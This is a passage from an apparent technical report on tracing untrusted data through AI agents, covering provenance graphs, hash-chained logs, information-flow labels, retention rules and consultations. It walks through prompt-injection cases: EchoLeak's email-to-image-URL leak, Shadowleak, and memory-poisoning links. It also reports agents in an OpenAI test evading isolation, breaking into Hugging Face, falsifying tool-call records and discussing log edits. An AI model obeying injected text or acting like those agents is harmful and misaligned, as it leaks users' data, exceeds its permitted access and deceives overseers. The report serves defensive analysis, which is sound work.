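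*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV model to language-model agents. It adds the AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and tool runs and model calls as types of activity. It links each model call to its prompt, its response and the language model's settings, and each tool run to the model calls that informed it. Because agents and ordinary software share one graph, an investigator can trace an error through both.

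Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, implements this. A programmer adds a one-line marker above each tool's code and wraps the object that calls the model. Flowcept then records inputs and outputs while the agent runs. A tool without the marker leaves no record of this kind, so one unmarked memory tool would break the chain at the point where the accounts firm needs it.

The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice affects the next, so a mistake on one layer can spread through thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues describe five queries that users can run on the graph, including where faulty data came from and which later results it affected. The accounts firm would run the same search,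 starting from the email.

The preliminary evaluation demonstrates the queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one, but it doesn't measure how often the answers are complete or how much the recording slows the agent. PROV-AGENT is meant for finding a model's mistakes and has no class for trust labels. An operator could add a label to each entity as an extra attribute, but other software would still have to determine its value. The graph also links each model call to its whole prompt, so the payment's ancestors would include everything the model was given that day.

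### Tamper-evident logs

Someone who commits or covers up a fraud may also alter the log. In a hash chain, the software computes a fingerprint for each entry from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes every later fingerprint.

A version simple enough to check by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, it uses zero as the previous fingerprint. Suppose an employee later edits the first entry so that the email appears to have contained the supplier's real account number, which ends in 117.

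| Entry | Number in the entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email read, account ending 482 | 482 (edited to 117) | 482 | 117 |
| Note saved, account ending 482 | 482 | 7 × 482 + 482 = 3,856 → 856 | 7 × 117 + 482 = 1,301 → 301 |
| Payment of 250 | 250 | 7 × 856 + 250 = 6,242 → 242 | 7 × 301 + 250 = 2,357 → 357 |

An auditor who wrote down 242 on the day of the payment will notice that the log now gives 357. This toy rule is easy to get around, because changing 482 to 1,482 leaves the fingerprint the same. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, where nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

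Without the auditor's copy, the employee could recompute the whole chain after the edit, and it would look consistent. The employee could also delete the last few entries unnoticed. Entries made since the last copy was sent have no protection, so a firm should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone who can't edit the log.

The chain also can't establish that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent records false details as "supplier's new bank details" on 2 March, the chain will preserve the false claim. If the operator has configured the mailbox as a trusted source, it will preserve the wrong label too. It also can't reveal an event that the software never logged. Its benefit to the firm is narrower but still useful, because an insider can't rewrite the history after the money has gone.

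Few agent systems seem to offer tamper-evident traces. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of them in the works they surveyed. Anthropic's memory versions are immutable, so a customer's agent can't rewrite them, but the customer still has to trust Anthropic, which holds them. Anthropic supplies a SHA-256 fingerprint of each memory's content to stop two writers from overwriting each other's changes, and a customer could copy those fingerprints into its own hash chain.

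### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how the company is bringing the ideas behind Fides into products. Most of the work uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Microsoft's engineers put the labels in a field of MCP messages meant for extra information. A tool call can carry one label for the whole call and others for particular arguments. Software that doesn't support labels can still process the messages.

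Tools can advertise their policies in the same way. Before a call, the agent's software evaluates the policy and allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. One published policy for messages to a Teams channel allows a message if the agent has read only trusted text, or if everyone in the channel already has permission to read the content. Otherwise, the software asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

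The components are at quite different stages.

| Component | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a kit for building agents | Security module ships with the Python core package | Developers have to switch it on |
| GitHub's MCP server | Adds labels to results if the client requests them | One label for each whole result |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant | Experimental, behind a flag named FIDES_IFC | Policies for selected GitHub tools only |
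| Gateway that adds labels to other servers | Open-source prototype | Someone has to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy |
| Labels as part of the MCP standard | Planned proposal | The MCP community has yet to agree on it |

The Agent Framework module is the closest to Fides and uses the same hidden variables and isolated model. Developers can set it either to block a call that breaks a policy or to refer the call to a person. Copilot CLI is simpler and keeps one label for everything the agent has read so far.

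Labeling an agent's context is enough to stop a known attack on coding assistants. In the attack, a stranger opens an issue in a public GitHub repository and asks for details from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the issue, looks up the private data and posts it as a public comment. With labels, the agent's context is marked untrusted after it reads the issue and private after it reads the private files, and the policy forbids public posts from a context with both labels.

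GitHub's labels are coarse, however. The server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, so a customer's message becomes trusted when an employee pastes it into a private issue.

For tools without labels, Microsoft suggests guessing the labels from the descriptions that MCP tools already have. Results from a tool that reaches the outside world would count as untrusted, while results from a closed tool would inherit the label of the call's arguments. This would fail in the accounts case. Searching the agent's own notes is a closed operation and the clerk's request is trusted, so the false account number would be labelled trusted.

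Microsoft describes labels that pass between tool calls within a run, but it does not describe a memory that keeps them between sessions. A firm could use the gateway to add one by writing a labelling function for its memory tool that stores the label with each note and restores it on retrieval. This function would probably protect the accounts firm more than any of the ready-made policies, but the firm would have to test it like any other security code.

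### Reviewing alerts and re-checking memory

When an action breaks a policy, these products mostly ask the person using the agent to approve it. That makes sense for a programmer who knows what a comment should contain. In the accounts case, that person would be the clerk who asked for the payment and wants it to go through, so the alert should instead go to whoever confirms new bank details, along with the email the number came from. Microsoft notes that its dialogs can show where untrusted data came from, but concedes that frequent approvals make people less vigilant.

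Alerts about suspected injections should go to the security team, since a clerk can't tell whether other mailboxes received the same message. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's guide then has investigators build a timeline of the user's Copilot activity, list the files and emails it refers to, and use that list to estimate how far the damage extends. This estimate covers what the agent read. To find out what the agent later did as a result, investigators would need the data parents, which the audit log lacks.

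An agent update is a good time to re-check the agent's memory, because a new filter or policy normally examines only new writes. If the firm starts blocking unverified bank details in April, the note from March will still be there. A sensible procedure is to make the store read-only during the update, run the new checks on every existing note, and quarantine any that fail, together with anything derived from them. Staff should then repeat some test payments in a fresh session, since many repairs in Wang, Yu and colleagues' experiments failed when the agent was asked the same question again.

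Microsoft's audit records include the versions of the agent and the model. If a firm stores the same details with each note, it can find everything that a faulty version wrote. The memory product also has to support corrections. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets a firm restore an earlier version of the memory and remove content from its history.

### How long to keep records

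The accounts fraud might be discovered when the real supplier asks for its money, say on 20 April, 49 days after the email arrived. By then, a 30-day log of agent activity would no longer contain records of the email or the payment. i-SCOOP, a business-technology site, reports that Anthropic keeps memory versions for 30 days and recent versions for longer. The original version of the note should survive if the agent never changed it, but if the agent reworded it on 10 March and dropped the sender's name, the version with the name could be gone.

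Microsoft keeps audit records of non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days, and only for customers who pay for the records by volume. In the accounts case, a record made on 2 March would expire on 29 August. It would still be available if a supplier complained in April, but the agent could still use the same note in December, when nobody could trace it.

Any fixed retention period has this weakness, because a note can remain in memory after the record of its origin is deleted. It would be safer to keep a note's provenance for as long as the note, or anything derived from it, remains in memory, and then for as long as a fraud usually takes to be discovered. Operators can limit how much provenance they must store by deleting old notes. A note that the agent hasn't used for a year carries risk and brings little benefit, and once it and anything derived from it are deleted, the final retention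 period for its records can begin.

An accounts department can afford to store the full text of its agent's tasks, so storage costs are a weak objection at that scale. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, each task makes ten model calls, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history. OpenTelemetry's field for prompts holds the whole history sent with each call, so the trace would store 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens per task. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 4.4 gigabytes a month. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards reduces this to 0.8 gigabytes. A company with millions of tasks a day might not want to keep the text of every one.

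Privacy is the harder problem. The full text of an agent's work includes customers' addresses, employees' complaints and anything else people put in emails, and European data protection law requires firms to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Wang advises operators to write rules before they start recording text, including who may retrieve it and when the firm will delete it. If the firm stores provenance separately from the text, it could delete the email after some months but keep r1 to r5, with a sender reference that means nothing outside the firm.

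Deletion also has to work with a tamper-evident log. The firm can delete a customer's message without breaking the chain if the chain contains only a fingerprint of the text, rather than the text itself. But a bare fingerprint of an eight-digit account number is not anonymous, because a computer can quickly try all 100 million possibilities. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and to delete that number along with the text.

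The ability to erase data is also useful to a fraudster. Anthropic lets customers redact old versions of a memory, and its programming reference, *Memory Versions*, includes a field that identifies who performed an operation. Firms should give permission to redact to someone who has no access to payments.

### Log duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must support monitoring by the provider and by the organisation that uses the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, again for logs under their control. Other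 laws, particularly data protection law, can change these periods.

These duties have not started. The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

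An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, since the Act's list doesn't include ordinary accounting. The benefits agent in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would be high-risk if a public authority used it to decide eligibility. Article 12 would then require a log that helps reveal risks, and a false policy note that leads to wrongful denials is surely such a risk. But the article doesn't mention memory writes, links between pieces of data or protection against tampering. What must be logged will depend largely on how providers and regulators interpret "events".

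An authority that relied on a 180-day setting would delete its logs slightly too early, because the minimum period is six months, which is always at least 181 days.

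## Incident reports: what investigators could and could not trace

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public documentation to trace untrusted data from its entry to its effects. In EchoLeak, researchers used one email to extract data from a Microsoft assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft described how companies used links to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Missing records limited what anyone could learn from each case. But they don't explain why OpenAI staff took more than three weeks after seeing the agents' improvised message board to connect the agents to the break-in.

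### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses public documents to describe the attack path.

1. The email reached an employee's mailbox. It read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's prompt-injection detector let it through.
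2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal data.
3. Copilot followed the instructions in the email and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker by way of a trusted Microsoft service.

The employee did not have to click anything. The mailbox served the same purpose as agent memory in the accounts case, because the email could stay there until a question brought it into Copilot's context.

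Nobody has reported a real victim. Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft completed the fix in May, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral cite Microsoft as saying it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports a stronger claim from Microsoft, that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Outsiders can't check either claim, because Microsoft runs the service and holds most of the logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Those scores describe what an attacker could do, so they aren't evidence that anyone was harmed.

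The demonstration also does not show whether a customer could have traced such a leak, because the researchers had built the path themselves. Copilot's answer would not have helped a real victim, since the email told Copilot not to mention it. A list of retrieved documents, written by the software that fetched them, would be more reliable. The audit records that Microsoft now offers include such a list and flag any prompt injection the detector finds, but the detector had missed this email. The records would probably have shown it as one unflagged email among several.

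Shadowleak, a similar demonstration, would have left the customer even less to trace. An email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail inbox and send data to an outside address. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

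### Which control would have stopped EchoLeak

The software developer Willison (2025) attributes leaks of this kind to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents the leak. Reddy and Gujral rate eight controls against the steps of the attack, and the table shows their ratings for the injection and the final leak.

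| Control | Stops the email from steering Copilot | Stops the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Tag outside text and tell the model not to obey it | Yes | No |
| Use only internal sources by default | Yes | No |
| Restrict the format of answers | Yes | No |
| Allow only approved web addresses | Not applicable | Yes |
| Tighten the rules on what the display may load | Not applicable | Yes |
| Load images only through a checked relay | Not applicable | Yes |
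| Ask a person before using outside content | Yes | Yes |
| Scan outgoing data | Not applicable | No |

These ratings are informed opinion. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, although one sentence in their paper calls the ratings test results. The second row also conflicts with their text, where they argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. Asking a person about outside content would require a prompt for almost every question about a mailbox.

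The easiest place to stop the leak was the last step, when the employee's software displayed the answer. If the software had refused to load images from addresses that the model wrote, the data would have stayed inside the company, whatever instructions the email contained. This control needs no labels. A label check would also have worked, but only if it covered the display step. Fides, for example, checks tool calls, and Copilot did not need a tool call to send the data out. An operator who lists an agent's sinks by going through its tools would miss the chat window.

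### Recommendations planted through links

Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes buttons whose request also includes an instruction to remember the company that runs the site as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to memory, it may favour that company in conversations weeks later.

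Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts contained complete marketing copy. Free software packages and website plug-ins generate the buttons, so companies need no technical skill to create them.

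This entry point is difficult for label tracking because the planted sentence arrives as the user's own request. The Fides threat model treats the user's messages as trusted, so a system that followed it would label the planted memory as trusted. The assistant's software can detect that the text came from a link and that the user didn't type it. If it recorded this and labelled the text as untrusted, later sessions could treat "a trusted source for financial advice" as an advertiser's claim.

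Microsoft could see the attempts but not their effects. Its report doesn't state how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory is hypothetical. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot. The test with the simulated benefits agent showed that one false note can change decisions, but nobody has measured whether these prompts do the same.

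Microsoft advises security teams to run three searches:

- emails that contain links to AI assistants with suspicious prompts;
- Teams messages that contain such links;
- records of users who clicked on them, for customers with Microsoft's Safe Links feature.

All three look for a link to a known assistant whose prompt contains a word such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" or "cite". This word list will miss some planted prompts, such as one to "always prefer" a certain supplier, and catch some harmless ones, such as a request to "cite your sources".

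The searches cover a week by default and at most 30 days. A customer therefore can't repeat Microsoft's 60-day review from its own raw data, and a planted memory can outlast every record of the click that created it. Searches of email and Teams also miss people who click a button on a website. Microsoft suggests applying the same search to web proxy logs, device records and browser history, which would find some of these people.

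A match proves only that a link existed or that someone clicked it. To learn whether the assistant saved anything, someone has to open its list of memories, which most assistants let users view and edit. This would be slow for a security team responsible for 5,000 employees unless it could search all the assistants' memories centrally.

The best control for this case is to require the user's confirmation before the assistant saves anything from a pre-filled prompt, and to display the link's address with the request. The protections Microsoft lists include filters, monitoring, user control over memories, and separation of outside content from user instructions. Separation may not help much if the assistant treats the link's text as the user's instruction. Least privilege helps only if it covers memory, because saving to memory was the only power the assistant used that an administrator could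 have removed.

### The evidence trail at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages, where some left notes that others acted on. The notes were tainted data even though no outsider wrote them, because they came through a channel OpenAI had not approved. Agents also found login details that people had exposed on the web and shared them through the notes. Between 11 and 13 July they used exposed login details and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the company's production systems and download four private code repositories.

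METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research. Their main sources were a copy of the main message board, whose 1.2 million entries combined into more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning.

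The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Still, the accounts firm would need the same kind of search after its fraud.

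The agents had made this easier by including names in their messages, often both the sender's and the recipient's, so that replies would reach the right place. An operator can't rely on agents to do this, since the accounts agent's note did not name the sender.

Unlike a log of actions, the reasoning text gave investigators a possible motive. METR concluded that the agents were mostly looking for clues about how the test was scored, and less for stolen answers. The reasoning text is weaker evidence than the record of messages because it is the model's own account. But METR found that the agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, although many discussed altering the record of their actions.

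### How long detection took

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column shows the number of days until 20 July, when the company concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

| Date | Event | Days before 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message in the shared store | 69 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
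| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the store | 15 |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | 1 |

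The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI and came almost eight days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. While investigating the attack on OpenAI, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored with another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and the same storage account in its own investigation. Neither company could have made the connection as quickly from its own logs alone.

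Most of the delay had little to do with missing logs. On 27 June responders knew that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the run continued. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. That seems fair, though the warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight.

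OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of model reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has tested this, and confirming OpenAI's claims was outside METR's remit. The events of 27 June also showed that an earlier alert isn't enough by itself. A more convincing change is the new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

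Proper isolation, with a separate package store for each agent, would have prevented the agents from reading each other's notes, but OpenAI had believed that its environment was already isolated. After the outage it rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaws it had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new board. Labels would have been hard to apply to the new notes because agents wrote them in folder names, which few designers would think to treat as a source of text. Stopping the run in June would have been simpler than isolating the agents or labelling their notes.

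### Gaps in the Hugging Face record

METR's account has gaps even though few investigators get so much material.

- **Times.** The transcripts had only approximate start and end times and none for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the rest and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- **Lost activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent did, partly because the test environment sometimes reset itself. METR estimates that it saw a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board.
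- **Earlier messages.** METR saw no board messages from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new store. OpenAI writes that it preserved the old storage, so the messages may still exist.
- **False entries.** About 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call records that agents had falsified. All those that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't exclude subtler ones.
- **Later edits.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator access to the store. METR thinks it unlikely that they deleted or changed messages, but cannot rule it out.

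OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries, unless OpenAI means attempts to edit existing entries. METR found no successful edits of that kind in the transcripts it read.

Fingerprints of the log, taken regularly and stored where the agents couldn't reach them, would have shown whether the board was later edited. They would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, because those entries were false when first written. To catch such entries, an investigator needs a record from another system, such as a network log of the traffic that left the agent's machine.

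The volume of text was another source of uncertainty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so during six days at OpenAI the investigators spent about $400,000 in free computing credits on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR saw no deliberate deception but doubts that it would have detected any. A firm that records everything its agents do will have the same problem on a smaller scale unless it also records where each piece of data came from.

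### No denominator

A single documented case proves that a path exists. It can also reveal a record that a designer would not have thought to keep, such as whether a prompt came from a link. But none of these reports gives a rate. Microsoft counted 50 prompts but did not publish how many links it had reviewed, and its sample came from email traffic, while the buttons mostly sit on websites. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. This count covers only known cases, many of which may not involve tainted data.

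The reports also give a skewed picture of controls, because a control that works usually leaves nothing to report. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's detector, but the published accounts don't include how many other emails the detector stopped in the same months. An operator who ranked controls by how often they fail in incident reports could rank the most widely used ones worst simply because attackers encounter them most often.

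Poor records distort the sample further. If the accounts firm had no record linking the payment to the email, it might put the loss down to a clerk's mistake, and nobody would count it as a case of tainted data. The companies that publish reports also have interests in what they say. Microsoft sells the security products it advises customers to search, and OpenAI set the period that METR investigated and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions without a note in the text.

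To estimate how often such events happen, researchers would need reports of blocked attempts and near misses, and the number of tasks in which such an event could have occurred. A firm can collect this data for its own agent by counting the tasks the agent ran, the actions the firm's controls held back, and the held actions that a person then found to be fraudulent.

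## Consultations and surveys: what organisations say they do and want first

Few firms publish counts of blocked attempts, but many will say which controls they use and which they want. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST held a consultation on agent security, and several industry surveys asked organisations how well they can follow what their agents do. The replies to NIST most often mentioned least privilege, isolation and checks on a running agent. In one of the surveys, most respondents said they could trace an agent's actions. The accounts firm could do this too and still never find the fraudster's email, because a record of an agent's actions may not show which data led to them.

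### What NIST asked, and who answered

NIST published its request on 8 January 2026 and accepted comments until 9 March. Its main question about controls was which ones could improve the security of agents, and how mature they are in research and in practice. It suggested three categories:

- controls on the model, such as making it more robust to prompt injection;
- controls on the agent system, such as restrictions on data or tools and continuous monitoring;
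- human oversight, such as approvals for consequential actions, network permissions and "management of sensitive and untrusted data".

NIST listed untrusted data under human oversight, although Fides and CaMeL manage it with software. Other questions covered detecting incidents after deployment, monitoring the places where agents act, and legal and privacy obstacles to monitoring. None mentioned provenance, labels or an agent's long-term memory. A respondent could answer every question without discussing them, so a response that omits provenance is weak evidence that the organisation considers it unimportant.

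The request also excluded chatbots and search-based assistants that don't act autonomously, unless a comment tied them directly to agent security. EchoLeak would arguably have been excluded, because Copilot leaked the data by displaying an answer.

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that more than 930 organisations and individuals commented. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the US-based Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) count over 80 substantive comments, or about one in eleven. They link to filings from about 70 organisations, most of which develop AI, sell software or advice, or represent companies that do. JPMorgan Chase and two banking associations are among the few exceptions. No organisation on the list is obviously comparable to the accounts firm.

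NIST's own analysis appeared in May. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. NIST had not asked anyone to rank controls, and the abstract of its analysis contains no ranking. (NIST does assign priorities in its Cyber AI Profile, which is a separate document.)

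### What the filings recommend most

Wallsten and Lam say the most recommended set of controls is least privilege, isolation and runtime governance (rules that software enforces while the agent runs). The table lists the filers they name under four themes.

| Theme | Filers named | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, isolation, runtime governance | Booz Allen, Autodesk, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat, Splunk | Limits on what an agent can reach and do |
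| Monitoring | Partnership on AI, Splunk, CSET, Elastic | Better standards for logging, and systems that spot unusual behaviour |
| Human oversight | ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit, Okta | Approval for consequential actions, with more oversight where the stakes are higher |
| Data provenance | Nielsen, Cloudflare, OpenID Foundation, HAI.AI | Metadata about origin, and cryptographic signatures |

These names are examples. Wallsten and Lam don't publish the number of filers who supported each theme, so their review doesn't show how many more supporters least privilege had than provenance. However, their separate list of the most repeated concrete requests includes least privilege, monitoring with rollback, and human oversight, but not provenance.

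The four members of the provenance group also differed in what they wanted. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, proposed "Data Nutrition Labels" and metadata about where data comes from. The other three concentrated on signatures and cryptographic proof, which can establish who sent or authorised something but not whether its contents are correct. If the accounts agent signs a payment order containing the fraudster's account number and sends it to a payments sub-agent, the signature will still be valid. Ouyang and Hou found the same weakness in their memory experiments, where signatures alone did not stop attacks that worked through the agent's own summaries.

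The themes also overlap. A Fides policy that refuses a payment because of its labels is both a form of runtime governance and what Wallsten and Lam call a deterministic enforcement layer, a check outside the model that applies fixed rules whatever the model writes. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all asked for at least one such layer. Support for a check at the sink is therefore strong, but filers who want one do not necessarily want it to use labels.

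Monitoring has similar limits. Elastic proposed a security centre that learns an agent's normal behaviour and isolates agents that depart from it. The fraudulent payment of 16 March was made out to a regular supplier for a genuine invoice, so it would look normal unless the system also compared account numbers.

Many filers sell what they recommend. Okta sells identity management and wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy sells web domains and proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. Wallsten and Lam observe that several filers are promoting their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for a standard. These companies may well be right, since people who build a control usually know why it matters. But the number of recommendations for a control depends partly on how many companies sell it, and few companies so far sell labels for agent memory. The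 judgement that monitoring is essential but immature is easier to trust. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, considers the standards underdeveloped, but so do Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The choice of controls could have lasting effects even if NIST's guidance is voluntary. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to treat a published standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only filer to warn directly that guidance designed around the largest companies could shut out small ones. A requirement to keep full provenance could do so if NIST wrote it for companies with large engineering staffs.

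### Perplexity and Anthropic on untrusted data

Perplexity, which sells an AI search service and a browser agent, discussed data-flow tracking directly in its filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues use CaMeL as their example of a system that keeps tainted variables from influencing privileged operations. Their reservation is that someone has to define the legitimate flows in advance, and users of a general-purpose agent keep making requests that nobody foresaw. CaMeL's poor results on open-ended benchmark tasks support this.

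Li and colleagues describe input filters and trained resistance as active research with some early use in products. They rate lists of permitted tools and human confirmation as the most mature layer because many deployed agents already use them, so the rating reflects adoption rather than effectiveness. In the same filing, they warn of approval fatigue. A list of permitted tools would not have stopped the accounts fraud, since the agent needs the payment tool.

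In its filing, Anthropic (2026) describes a threat very similar to the accounts fraud and calls it "persistent memory poisoning". The input filter clears the text long before the agent acts, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted context. Anthropic adds that an agent can also poison its own memory by saving a mistaken inference. If the accounts agent misread a genuine email and stored the wrong number, the firm would need the same provenance record to find the error, even though no attacker was involved. Anthropic based its description of these threats on its own research and simulated attacks, not on observed incidents.

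Its remedies do not include labels or taint tracking. Anthropic divides controls into four layers: the model, its tools, the harness (its word for the scaffolding) and the execution environment. It places logging in the harness, because every action passes through it. Two of its suggestions would have stopped the fraud without any tracking:

- **Narrower tools.** An agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to be able to pay anyone at all. A tool that accepted only accounts the firm had already verified would have rejected the new number. Anthropic concedes that support for such fine limits is uneven.
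- **Isolation between sessions.** If nothing from one session could contaminate another, the note of 2 March could not have affected the payment of 16 March. Applied strictly, this would also remove the memory that the firm wanted.

Neither company claims to have solved the problem of tracing data between agents. Anthropic writes that there is no established way to verify the integrity of what agents pass to each other, and that a parent agent is likely to trust a sub-agent's report more than a raw tool result. A parent agent can therefore trust tainted text more because it came through a sub-agent. Li and colleagues point out that a decision may involve several agents, shared files and retries, which makes it hard to audit.

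Anthropic also reports that experienced users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step about twice as often as new users do, but interrupt it more often. It concludes that oversight has moved from approval to intervention. This may work for a programmer who watches the agent edit files, but a clerk has little chance to interrupt a bank transfer. The finding is therefore a reason to save approval requests for actions that are hard to interrupt, such as payments to new accounts.

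Other filers asked for better records, but mainly of what agents were authorised to do rather than of the data that influenced them. BSA, a software trade group, warned that attackers could poison the information agents retain, and encouraged NIST to study "cryptographic chains of custody" that document what an agent may do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes a call for durable logs so that organisations can reconstruct events and assign responsibility.

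### What developers document

A buyer who wants to know what an agent records has to rely largely on its developer's documentation. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business workflow platforms. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information available by the end of 2025, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents.

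| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| Documented isolation of the agent's environment | 9 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty. They are also the agents most likely to process an invoice unattended, since six of the 30 products let an event such as a new email start a run without human involvement.

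A product may have a control even where the Index leaves the field empty, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the products. The Index can also miss recent changes. It describes Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, as proceeding without approval steps once a task starts, and lists no documented isolation for it. Perplexity recommended both controls to NIST just over two months after the Index's cut-off date. The company may have added them by then, or may already have had them without documenting them.

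Even the ten agents with detailed traces may not help an investigator. A trace on the user's screen is useful during the task, but an investigator working weeks later needs a saved copy. That copy would also have to connect the payment to a note from another session, and the published counts do not cover whether traces do this.

### Surveys on tracing an agent's actions

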